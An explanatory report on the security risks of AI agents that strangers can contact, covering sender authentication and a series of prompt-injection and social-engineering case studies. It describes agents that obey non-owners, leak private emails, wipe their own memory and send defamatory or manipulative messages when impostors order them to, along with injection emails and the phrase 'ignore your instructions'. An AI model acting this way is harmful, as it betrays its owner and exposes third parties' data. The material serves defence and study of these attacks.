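# Risks of Making AI Agents Publicly Contactable by Strangers

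## What it means for an AI agent to have a public address

A publicly contactable AI agent is a program, run by a language model, that can receive messages from people its owner doesn't know. It may have an email address, a phone number, a handle on a chat service or an account on a marketplace. It reads incoming messages and can act on them, often before any person has seen them. In 2026 several large technology companies began to offer the general public agents that meet or nearly meet this description. The risks come mostly from the people who contact the agent. A stranger can try to talk it into doing something it shouldn't, extract private information from it, run up its costs or send it repeated unwanted messages. The agent can also become a nuisance to the people it writes to.

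An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands), to take actions over many steps. Its owner is the person or organisation that it works for and that may change its permissions. A stranger is any human or agent that contacts it and that the owner has not approved. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week field study of such agents, uses nearly the same definitions, but its term "non-owners" also includes the owner's colleagues and friends. It also warns against treating a sender's displayed identity as proof of authority.

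A public address is an email address, number, handle, account or network endpoint through which strangers can reach the agent. It is risky because it lasts, anyone can use it, and the agent processes messages without a person reading them first.

Because the address lasts, it ends up in other people's contact lists, sign-up forms and search results, and a stranger whose first message fails can try again with better wording. Anyone can use it without an introduction and usually without paying, and the sender need not be human. Moltbook, a discussion site restricted to AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, according to Shapira and colleagues. The lack of a human reader matters most, because the agent that first reads a message also has the power to send, book, pay or delete, whereas junk mail does harm only when a person opens it and acts on it.

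The risk comes largely from combining three properties that are ordinary on their own. The address is long-lasting, anyone can write to it, and the agent acts without supervision. A company's enquiries address lasts for decades and is open to anyone, but staff read what comes in. A thermostat acts unsupervised, but only on its owner's commands. Most defences work by removing one of the three properties, which reduces the risk considerably. The owner limits who may write, reviews the agent's planned actions, or gives it an address that expires.

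### A chatbot, a mailbox assistant and an agent with its own address

A chatbot on a shop's website also answers anyone without supervision, but it usually poses much less risk than an agent with a public address. The shop designed it for strangers, the conversation ends when the visitor closes the page, and the chatbot has no access to anyone's private correspondence. Its tools seldom do more than look up an order, so a visitor who manipulates it usually gets only a nonsensical answer. The risk is greater if the chatbot can issue refunds.

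When an assistant reads its owner's mailbox, the public address belongs to the owner, and a stranger who writes to it may not know that the assistant exists. The assistant still reads strangers' messages when the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The owner has usually started the run and can look at the same mailbox, which gives some protection. But the assistant may also have access to years of bank letters, medical results and password resets.

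Strangers can write directly to an agent that has its own address, continue the conversation over many rounds, and see what each attempt achieves. The owner may never open the agent's mailbox. In one respect, a separate mailbox is safer than sharing the owner's, since it starts with nothing private in it and the owner can keep the agent away from everything else. But many owners will not restrict the agent this way, because it is more useful with access to their calendar, files and accounts. An agent with both a public address and full access to its owner's mailbox has the risks of both arrangements.

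### The path of one message

Suppose a freight company runs an agent to track deliveries. In *We've raised $6M to build the first email inboxes for AI agents*, Aujla reports this use among customers of AgentMail, a start-up that supplies mailboxes for agents. A haulier who has never dealt with the freight company writes to say that load 4471 will come on Friday instead of Thursday.

A mail server first receives the message and stores it. The server can use sender authentication to check whether the message came from the domain in its sender address. No model has run yet, and these steps cost almost no money.

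The next stage is admission, where an admission policy determines which messages reach the model. The policy may let everything through, or only messages from senders on an allowlist, a list the owner has approved. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, gives the owner several settings for this. Ordinary software applies the policy by fixed rules, so the wording of the haulier's email cannot affect whether it is admitted, though it can affect what happens afterwards.

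Activation is the start of a model run because a message has arrived. It can happen immediately if a service such as AgentMail alerts the owner's program through a webhook, an automatic web request sent whenever an event occurs. The agent can also check for new mail on a timer. OpenClaw's "heartbeat", for example, starts the model every 30 minutes by default with a checklist of tasks, which can include answering email. Each run costs the owner money, and with a webhook, strangers decide how often the model runs. The owner can control the frequency by using a timer instead, but replies will be slower.

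The haulier's email then enters the model's context, which is all the text the model receives for that run. On every turn, OpenClaw also adds the agent's persona, its operating instructions, its notes on using its tools and a profile of the user. The owner's instructions and the stranger's email therefore reach the model in a single stretch of text. The program can label the email as coming from outside, and developers train models to respect such labels, but this does not guarantee that a model will.

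Now the model can use tools. It writes a request to look up load 4471 and another to change the date, and the program around it carries them out. The program uses the agent's permissions, which the owner granted for the owner's purposes. The haulier has no right to edit the company's delivery schedule, but his email has just changed it, which in this case is what the company wants.

The agent replies to confirm Friday. The reply carries information out of the company, if only that load 4471 exists and that someone or something answers at this address. It also starts another exchange of messages.

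Last, the agent may save something to its memory, such as a note that this haulier tends to run late. OpenClaw keeps a file of long-term memories and a daily log, and it prompts the model to save anything important before compressing older parts of a conversation. The agent can edit these files and its own operating instructions. A stranger's message can therefore keep affecting the agent's behaviour long after the exchange ends, even if the email is deleted.

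Two kinds of attack can arrive this way. The first is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in something the agent reads as an instruction from the owner and follows it. For example, the haulier's email might end with small print asking automated assistants to close their replies with a haiku about lorries, and the agent's confirmation then includes one. The second is social engineering, which means getting someone to act against their own or their principal's interest by pretext, pressure or false authority. The haulier might openly write to the agent and falsely claim that the depot manager agreed over lunch that the agent would sign its emails "Captain Pallet" this week, and that the change has to happen before noon. If the agent changes its signature, this is social engineering.

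The two kinds of failure overlap in practice, but they have different causes. In the haiku case, the model confuses who is giving orders. In the other, the model may correctly identify the request as coming from a haulier and still accept a false story about the manager. A model that never confused data with instructions would be immune to the haiku but could still sign itself Captain Pallet. This matters a great deal for agents with public addresses because their work is to respond to strangers' requests, and refusing them all would make the agents safe but useless.

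### Why owners want reachable agents

One reason to make an agent reachable is that most online services ask for an email address at sign-up and send their confirmations to it, so an agent without an address has to use its owner's. Aujla, who sells mailboxes for agents through AgentMail, calls email the most fundamental source of identity online. He says AgentMail's customers run agents that negotiate with vendors, send payment reminders for loans and manage support mailboxes. These uses are easy to believe, but the claim that thousands of people use the mailboxes to run millions of agents comes from the company itself.

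These tasks all require that someone else be able to reply to the agent. An agent that can only send mail cannot agree on a price or a time with anyone. The owner cannot always list the agent's correspondents in advance, because the agent may need to hear from suppliers or buyers the owner does not yet know. Accepting mail only from approved senders removes much of the danger, but also much of the benefit for this kind of work.

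A separate address can also be more secure. An owner who wants an agent to arrange deliveries can give it a mailbox just for deliveries instead of access to their entire personal mailbox.

### Who can write to the agents of late 2026

The products on sale differ widely in how open they are. OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched on 29 September 2026, have so far been among the more closed. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post, describes an agent with its own cloud computer that can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A month later, OpenAI let Pro subscribers in the United States text their dots by iMessage or RCS, the newer standard for text messages on Android phones. The company said that the conversation is strictly between the owner and the dot, according to Sood's *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (2026). Begeek's *Les Dots d'OpenAI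 deviennent accessibles par SMS* (2026) specifies that only one user can write to a given dot, and that the dot can write only to that person. The owner can therefore reach a dot by text, but strangers can't. If the owner connects a mailbox, strangers' words reach the dot through their emails, as they do with the mailbox assistant.

OpenAI opened dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. Dots did not yet have email addresses, but *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that day that they soon will, and that owners will be able to copy a dot in on an email. The rule for text messages cannot simply carry over to email, because an email thread includes other people. Much will depend on whether the dot acts on what they write or only on what its owner writes. Owners can already choose what a dot may do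 on its own and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*.

SpaceXAI released a test version of its agent Grok Bot in August 2026. The bot works on a cloud computer with a browser, a file system and a terminal, and logs in to the websites its owner uses, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下Grok Bot新增专属邮箱，AI助手开始拥有独立“联络点* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 9 October, it began getting its own email addresses, which end in mail.grokbot.com. Hall (2026), in *Grok Bot just got its own email address*, quotes the company's list of uses: signing up for services, contacting businesses and scheduling time with someone. The company's announcement did not specify who may write to the address, but all of these uses require mail from senders the owner has not individually approved, so a closed address probably would not work.

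Meta's agent, Muse, shows that an agent can be open to strangers without having its own address. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported at the launch on 8 September that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from others) and that owners write to it privately in its own app or on WhatsApp. But Muse can also answer buyers on Facebook Marketplace. In late September, a standing message setting let it arrange the pickup of a keyboard at a Toronto seller's building without his knowledge, according to the seller in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address*, reported that Muse had given the buyer the address. The buyer reached Muse through the seller's own Marketplace account, which was lasting and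 open to people he did not know, and Muse answered before he had read anything.

With AgentMail, an agent can decide for itself to become reachable. A single call to the company's programming interface opens a working mailbox, with no human involved. Aujla writes that agents have begun to find the company through web search and open mailboxes for themselves. The owner of such an agent may not know that it has a public address.

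OpenClaw leaves nearly every decision to the owner. It connects a model the owner chooses to chat channels, memory, tools and a scheduler. It can run on a personal computer, where by default it can access all the machine's files, credentials and services. How exposed the agent is depends partly on the channel. In a group on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers and programmers, people other than the owner can address the agent directly unless the settings prevent it. Shapira and colleagues tested this arrangement.

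### The design of the Agents of Chaos study

The experiment ran for two weeks in early 2026, with six named agents on two Discord servers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine in the cloud, so that no participant's personal computer was at risk. The agents also had email accounts, which took a good deal of human help to set up. They had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions.

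The researchers began by giving the agents the names of people in the laboratory and telling them to find those people's addresses and send a greeting. Twenty AI researchers were then encouraged to probe the agents and break them if they could. They tried impersonation, social engineering, prompt injection and ways of using up the agents' resources. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong, including agents obeying people who were not their owners and disclosing sensitive information. It also describes five attempts that failed.

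The study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate rates, and reason that a single counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. That reasoning is sound, but it leaves open how likely a given stranger is to succeed against a given agent. The participants were experts trying to cause trouble, and the permissions were looser than a careful owner would allow.

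People initiated most of the agents' actions. Heartbeats and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so someone would have to message an agent to tell it to check its email. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an agent handles a stranger's request than of how it behaves when left unattended for a month.

Newer models have superseded Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and some of the tricks that worked on them may well fail now. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5: they could carry out a task such as sending an email, but could not reliably recognise when a situation was beyond them and hand it to the owner. A better model might do that more reliably, but a stranger's message would still enter the same context as the owner's instructions, and the model would still act on both with the owner's permissions.

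## How an agent can tell who is contacting it

An agent can give its owner's words more weight than a stranger's only if it can tell the two apart. It needs to know whether a message came from the address, number or account it shows, whether that sender is the owner, and whether the sender may make the request. Sender authentication checks only where the message came from. To find out whether the sender is the owner, the agent's software has to compare the verified address or account with a record the owner made earlier. What the sender may ask for is a matter of authorisation, which the owner has to decide in advance because no technical check on a message can determine it.

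An agent that trusts every verified sender will grant requests it should refuse. The haulier who moved load 4471 to Friday is who he says he is, and although he isn't the owner, he may change the date because he is carrying the load. If he emails the next day to ask what the freight company pays his competitors, the message will come from the same mailbox and pass the same checks, but the agent should refuse. The depot manager's emails are also genuine, and she works for the owner, but she isn't entitled to have the agent's memory wiped.

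### What the email checks establish

The sender's software fills in the "From" line of an email, and the basic mail protocol lets it put anyone's address there. Three later standards make forgery harder. Suppose an email shows a "From" address at northroad.example, the haulier's domain.

The receiving server can start with SPF (Sender Policy Framework). Besides the From line, an email has a return address, which the two servers exchange during delivery and readers don't normally see. The receiving server looks up the return address's domain in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, where the domain's owner has published a list of the machines that may send its mail. If the sending machine is on the list, the email passes. But SPF doesn't check the From line, so a fraudster can publish a list for his own domain, use that domain in the return address, put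 Northroad's address in the From line, and still pass.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message with a private key and names the domain it is signing for. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from DNS and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the domain's owner took responsibility for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. The fraudster can pass this check too, by signing for his own domain.

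DMARC ties these results to the address that readers see. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version, published in May by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. The receiving server checks that the domain in the From line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, which is called alignment. Under strict alignment, the two domains must be identical. Under relaxed alignment, which nearly all domain owners find sufficient, they need only belong to the same organisation, so a pass for mail.northroad.example also counts for northroad.example. One aligned pass, from either SPF or DKIM, is enough. The fraudster's message now fails because the domain that passed was his own, while the one in the From line is Northroad's.

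A domain's owner can also ask receiving servers to take no action on, quarantine or reject messages that fail DMARC, but the servers don't have to comply. Some legitimate mail fails, often because a mailing list or forwarding service changed it on the way, and mail from a domain without a DMARC record can't pass at all. An agent that dropped every email without a pass would lose some real customers.

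A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain for that message, as Herr and Levine stress. DMARC doesn't validate the part of the address before the @ sign. If an email from the depot manager's address passes, the freight company's mail system sent it, but only that system's controls prevent one employee from writing as another.

If a fraudster registers a lookalike domain such as northr0ad.example, with a zero in place of the letter o, and sets up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, his email passes every check because it really does come from that domain. Herr and Levine note that DMARC doesn't cover visually similar domains or the display name, the free text that mail programs show beside or instead of the address. An agent can detect lookalike domains better than a person can if it uses ordinary software to compare the sender's domain with a stored list,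 character by character, since an exact comparison always distinguishes a zero from an o. The advantage disappears if the owner leaves the comparison to the language model, which may well accept a familiar name in a plausible email.

A hijacked account is harder to deal with. A thief who has the depot manager's password sends mail through the company's real server, which signs it as usual. The full address is correct and passes any allowlist that includes the manager, so the agent can only judge the request itself. If the manager suddenly seems to want the agent to pay a haulier into a new bank account, the agent should have a person confirm the request by some means other than email.

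These checks help the agent only if the mail server removes messages that fail them or passes the results to the software that decides what to do with each message. Some owners may connect a model to a mailbox through a tool that returns only the sender's name, the subject and the text, so the agent doesn't receive the results.

### What a signed phone call establishes

Caller ID has the same weakness as the From line of an email, because the calling side supplies the number, which need not be that of the line making the call. A company can legitimately show its main number on calls from every desk, but a fraudster can also display a bank's number.

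The American remedy is a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, explains them in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The phone company that puts a call on the network attaches a digitally signed token to it. The token contains the calling number, the company's name and an attestation, a grade of A, B or C for how much the company knows about the caller. The recipient's phone company fetches the matching public key and checks the signature.

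The table gives the criteria for each grade and the percentage of calls with that grade that were robocalls (automated calls). The percentages come from *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software and gathers data from hundreds of phone companies that use the software.

| Attestation | What the signing company asserts | Robocalls among these calls, August 2026 |
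|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer, and has verified that the customer is associated with the number | 1.6% |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the number | 3.8% |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad, or cannot meet the criteria for A or B | 7.8% |

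An A attestation is therefore some evidence in a caller's favour, since robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls that month. But many unwanted calls get an A too. The FCC cites an October 2025 letter in which Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services, put the share of illegal calls with an A at 48%. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B.

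About half of illegal calls have an A, yet few calls with an A are robocalls, because legitimate calls vastly outnumber illegal ones and many of them also have an A. An agent that answered only A calls would get fewer robocalls, but it would still let in perhaps half of the fraudsters and turn away many honest callers whose calls arrive with a lower grade or no signature.

Many calls arrive unsigned. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet protocol networks, and a call loses its signature when it passes through older equipment. In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls that reached TransNexus customers were signed. That was the highest share the company had recorded, up from 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*.

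Some phone companies make false attestations because they serve robocallers and sign whatever they are given. Among the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls, 71% of signed calls had an A in August. Others make false attestations through carelessness. Transaction Network Services, a call-analysis company quoted by the FCC, found that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with 57% for smaller carriers.

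Criminals can also break into a legitimate caller's system, much as they can hijack a mailbox. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspected illegal calls to their source, found about 45 cases that year in which spoofed calls with an A came from a hacked calling platform. In 65% of the year's tracebacks, the company where the call began had signed it. This percentage doesn't apply to calls in general, because the group traces only suspicious ones, but it does show that many suspected callers can get their calls signed.

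In May 2026, the FCC proposed adding the three grades to its own rules and specifying what a phone company must do before assigning them. Stricter rules would make an A more reliable evidence about the number, but judging the purpose of the call would still require call screening.

### Why a familiar voice is no longer proof

People could once make up for unreliable caller ID by recognising the caller's voice. This is much less safe now that software can clone a particular person's voice from recordings. In the best-known American case, the phone company Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 robocalls with an A-level attestation, although they showed a false calling number and used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC found that Lingo had simply taken its customer's word that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

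How much voice cloning affects an agent depends on how the agent handles speech. If it converts the call to text before the model runs, the voice plays no part, and the only evidence that a caller is Chris is the caller's own claim. If it compares the voice with a stored sample of the owner's, a cloned voice could pass, because cloning software is built to imitate what the agent is checking. A poor match might still be a reason for suspicion, but a good match shouldn't be enough to authorize anything important. An owner who wants to give orders by phone can confirm them in an app where he has already logged in.

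### The impostor in the private channel

In case study 8 of the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, an agent passed an identity test and failed the same test soon after. The agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, and its owner was called Chris. The attacker, one of the researchers, used no disguise at first and repeatedly asked Ash on Discord for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to deal further with that account and said that such matters should go to Chris.

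The attacker then changed the display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord users can change their display names, but each account has a permanent user ID. Ash refused again because the ID still belonged to the person it had just refused.

Next, the attacker, still using the name Chris, opened a new private channel with Ash, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded there. Ash judged who was writing by the display name and tone, and asked for no further proof. It obeyed an order to shut the system down and deleted its persistent files, which held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of dealings with people. The attacker also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrator access by adding new instructions to its context. Shapira and colleagues consider this a full compromise of the agent.

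Ash identified the attacker in the shared channel because the attacker's old and new messages were in the same context and had the same user ID. Discord IDs don't vary between channels, so the same ID was available in the private channel. But Ash had no record there of Chris's ID or of the account it had just refused, so it had nothing to compare the ID with. Keeping the channels separate was reasonable, since it prevents one person's private conversation from appearing in another's. Ash needed a short list matching people to their user IDs that it could consult in every channel.

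Shapira and colleagues propose putting the owner's user ID, as well as his name, into the agent's standing instructions. This would probably have defeated the attack, because the attacker could copy Chris's name but not his ID. However, the check would still depend on the model comparing the IDs every time, and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own instructions, so anyone who got past the check once could have the agent replace the ID. It would be safer to keep the ID where the agent can't edit it and have ordinary software compare the IDs before the model runs.

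The researchers also point out that the remedy works only on Discord. Chris also has an email address and a phone number, and an owner whose agent uses all three channels needs a separate verified record for each. A stable identifier also can't help if someone steals the owner's account, because the thief would have the right ID.

The weakness remained after the two-week experiment ended. In a later test that used the same disguise, Ash obeyed an order to send a defamatory message to its entire mailing list.

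### From a verified sender to a permitted request

With a user ID, Ash could have known that the sender wasn't Chris, but not what other people are allowed to ask for. Most people who write to a public address are not the owner, and unless a rule prevents it, anyone whose message gets through can use the owner's permissions by asking. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

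The owner can solve part of this by writing down which identities may ask for which actions. At the freight company, a haulier with a verified address could look up and change the dates of the loads he is carrying. The depot manager could change any date and see what each haulier charges. Only the owner, logged in to the company's own app, could change the agent's permissions or delete its memory. Everyone else could ask a question or leave a message. The program around the model can check this list before it carries out a tool request, so a persuasive email doesn't change the list. To add a new person, the owner can use pairing, in which an unknown sender receives a code and waits for approval.

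How strictly an agent checks who is contacting it should depend on how much harm the requested action could do. A DMARC pass is enough for moving a delivery to Friday, because a mistake causes a day's delay and somebody will notice. Changing the bank account the company uses to pay a haulier requires stronger proof, because anyone who has hijacked the haulier's mailbox would also pass DMARC.

If an agent may only do what a list permits, somebody has to keep that list up to date. The list will never cover every reasonable request, so the agent will sometimes turn away a supplier with an unusual but sensible problem. An owner could let the model use its judgement on harmless matters and keep fixed rules for payments, deletions, private data and changes of permission.

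### When the stranger is another agent

Agents increasingly contact other agents, and engineers are developing ways for agents to identify themselves. One is A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google launched in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation. More than 100 technology companies support it, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). An agent that uses A2A publishes an "agent card", a file describing what it can do. Other agents read the card and send the agent tasks without a person arranging the exchange. The first stable version of the protocol, released in March 2026, added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

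Signing a card is optional. A publisher that signs one first puts it into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs the result. The reader puts the card into the same form, fetches the publisher's public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, nobody has changed the card since the holder of that key signed it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post by the software company API7, notes that the reader must still decide which signers to accept and what to do when a signer withdraws a key.

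A valid signature doesn't show that the description in the card is true, or that a person has looked at it. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, the server can rewrite a card for each request and sign the new version automatically, according to AG2's *Card signing*. A more basic limitation for the owner of a contactable agent is that the card identifies the agent receiving tasks, so it mainly protects those who contact that agent. To find out who is contacting it, the agent has to ask for the caller's credentials.

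Signed web requests do identify the caller. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard for them, which was still an IETF draft in September. The calling agent signs its request and includes a web address where it publishes its public keys. The receiving site fetches the keys and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. This lets the site recognise a caller it has dealt with before, much as a Discord user ID does, and limit or block that caller.

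Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone has authorised the request. An agent with a bad reputation can abandon its web address and start again with a new one. The draft doesn't cover the identity of human users either, so an agent that says it is booking a table for Maria can prove which service it belongs to but not that Maria exists.

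The draft requires the signature to cover the name of the site receiving the request, but not the request's body, where a message to an agent would usually be. If the body is unsigned, anyone who obtains the request could attach its signature to different text and send it to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A sender can prevent this substitution by also signing a digest of the body, a short code computed from its contents, and owners whose agents take orders this way should require it.

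Registries are meant to help a site learn more about an unfamiliar agent. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), a draft from May, describes a standard card, separate from the A2A one, that lists an agent's identity, purpose, expected number of requests and keys. The agent's operator supplies this information, so it isn't proof, but a site can compare the agent's behaviour with its stated purpose. If an agent registered for checking prices starts asking for customers' addresses, the site has good grounds to block it. However, a fraudster can fill in a card correctly and sign every request without revealing his intentions.

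### The state of American standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative covers how agents authenticate themselves, how owners limit their permissions and how systems log what they do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST planned to extend existing cybersecurity frameworks to agents and to examine whether agents need new ones.

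The most relevant document so far, NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists largely of questions. It asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should be permanent or last only for one task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The choice between permanent and temporary identities is difficult for public addresses because a permanent identity lets a recipient remember who has misbehaved, while a temporary one limits the damage if someone steals it.

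NIST took comments on the paper until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST was due to speak about the feedback and the agency's next steps at an industry event on 10 November, according to the programme entry, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A finished standard therefore still seems some way off, and it is unlikely to settle what a particular haulier may ask of a particular freight company's agent. For now, owners have to make their own arrangements using email checks, account IDs and any signatures the other side offers.

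## How strangers persuade agents to act against their owners

An agent can know who is writing to it and still do something it shouldn't, because it has to read the message to find out what the sender wants, and the wording can change what the agent does next.

### Why models confuse content with instructions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The owner's instructions and the stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The model calculates which token should come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It generates requests to use tools the same way it generates sentences. Any part of the sequence can influence the output, and nothing in the calculation ensures that the model treats only the owner's tokens as instructions.

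Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the site's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for a stranger's text, and even a label marking an email as a stranger's is more tokens. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these agents rather than a fixable bug.

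Even perfectly separating instructions from data would cause trouble, because agents need to act on what strangers tell them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval isn't an instruction, but the right response depends on whether it is true. An agent that ignored all such statements would be safe from false approvals but would also miss real ones.

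### From crude commands to plausible requests

Early attacks could be simple. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker could add instructions for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models that hadn't been trained on such tricks would often follow them. In 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never clicked on it.

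As models have become better at ignoring blunt commands, attackers have turned to the methods that fraudsters use on office workers. OpenAI reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Most of the tasks in it are routine, but one is to find an employee's name and address and submit them to what it calls a compliance system. The email also claims that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to do this. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. That request suited the attack unusually well, so the rate would probably be lower for a typical user.

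Many companies filter incoming text before it reaches the agent, classifying it as malicious or harmless. OpenAI reports that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. A filter can check for phrases such as "ignore your instructions", but to identify the restructuring email as an attack, it would need information about whether the meeting took place.

With an agent that has a public address, the attacker often doesn't need to hide anything. He can simply ask.

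### Requests that the agents obeyed

In case study 2 of the field study, Shapira and colleagues examined how far agents would comply with requests from people who weren't their owners, including some from outside the laboratory whom the owner had never mentioned to the agents. Natalie, one of the researchers, asked Doug and Mira, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, to run shell commands, list and transfer files, show her their contents and disclose emails that might be private. The agents did most of what she asked, without any involvement from their owner, Andy.

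The agents refused mainly when a request looked harmful. They agreed, for example, to find a way to upload an image to the web, which did nothing for Andy and used computing time he was paying for. They would have done better to check whether the person was entitled to the help. Refusing didn't always protect Andy either. When another researcher, Aditya, asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug became suspicious and declined, but gave away Andy's private email address while doing so.

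Aditya got much more information from Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. He raised a problem about lost emails and rejected each solution Ash offered. He then accused Ash of violating privacy, and Ash apologised. Next he told Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, specifying the columns and the file format. Ash sent him 124 records, each with a sender's address, a subject line and an internal message number. Most had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the emails, Ash sent a file with the text of nine emails, also unrelated to him.

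None of this required technical skill. The exact specification may have made the request look like a routine technical job, and the accusation left Ash having to make amends. A human clerk might fall for the same approach, though most would probably hesitate to hand over everyone else's mail.

Even two agents built on the same model can respond differently to the same request. Natalie separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When the two agents later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that Natalie was using the same sequence of requests on both of them. Mira agreed to stop, but had already moved the file.

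### A document that changed after the agent accepted it

In case study 10, a researcher gained lasting influence over Ash by proposing that they jointly write a "constitution", a set of rules for running the Discord server. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could edit it at any time. Ash saved a link to it in its memory file and consulted the document for guidance in later conversations.

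The researcher then added holidays to the constitution, each with its own customs. On one, agents were to speak in styles such as pirate slang. On another, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was to try to get other agents to shut down. After a reminder to check what day it was, Ash sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a table of banned members with invented reasons. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including Natalie. Ash also sent another agent, Jarvis, a link to the constitution and explained the document's purpose without being asked.

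Checking the document when Ash first accepted it would not have exposed the harmful parts, because they were added later. Saving a copy of the agreed text instead of a link would have kept those edits from reaching Ash. But an agent that regularly works from shared documents, such as a supplier's price list or a project plan, sometimes needs the current version.

### Attacks that the agents resisted

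The attacks that failed in the study were often the more technical ones. In case study 12, a researcher called Sam tried to make an agent publish a fake system announcement containing encoded instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised an attempt to extract data and refused. Sam then tried putting orders in an image, imitating configuration commands and adding tags that claimed administrator authority, but the agent resisted more than 14 variations. These tricks rely on a message's format to give it authority, and developers have had years to train models against them.

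In case study 15, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to stop obeying that person. Both agents recognised this as social engineering and refused.

The agents' reasoning was weaker than the result suggests. To check the story, they asked Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy, and accepted the reply that it was. A thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on that same Discord account. When the researcher offered other proof of his identity, such as a photograph, the agents rejected that too. This was a reasonable response to an attacker, but an owner who had really lost his accounts could not have regained control through the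 agents unless he had arranged a way to do so in advance.

Shapira and colleagues caution that a failed attack doesn't prove an agent safe. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one found a version that worked. But twenty researchers could make only a limited number of attempts. The best public evidence on what happens with thousands of attempts comes from a challenge that began the same month.

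### The hackmyclaw challenge

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw agent called Fiu an email address and access to a file of secrets, then invited readers of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, to try to make it reveal the file. Fiu received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days, and none of them extracted the secret, according to *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026).

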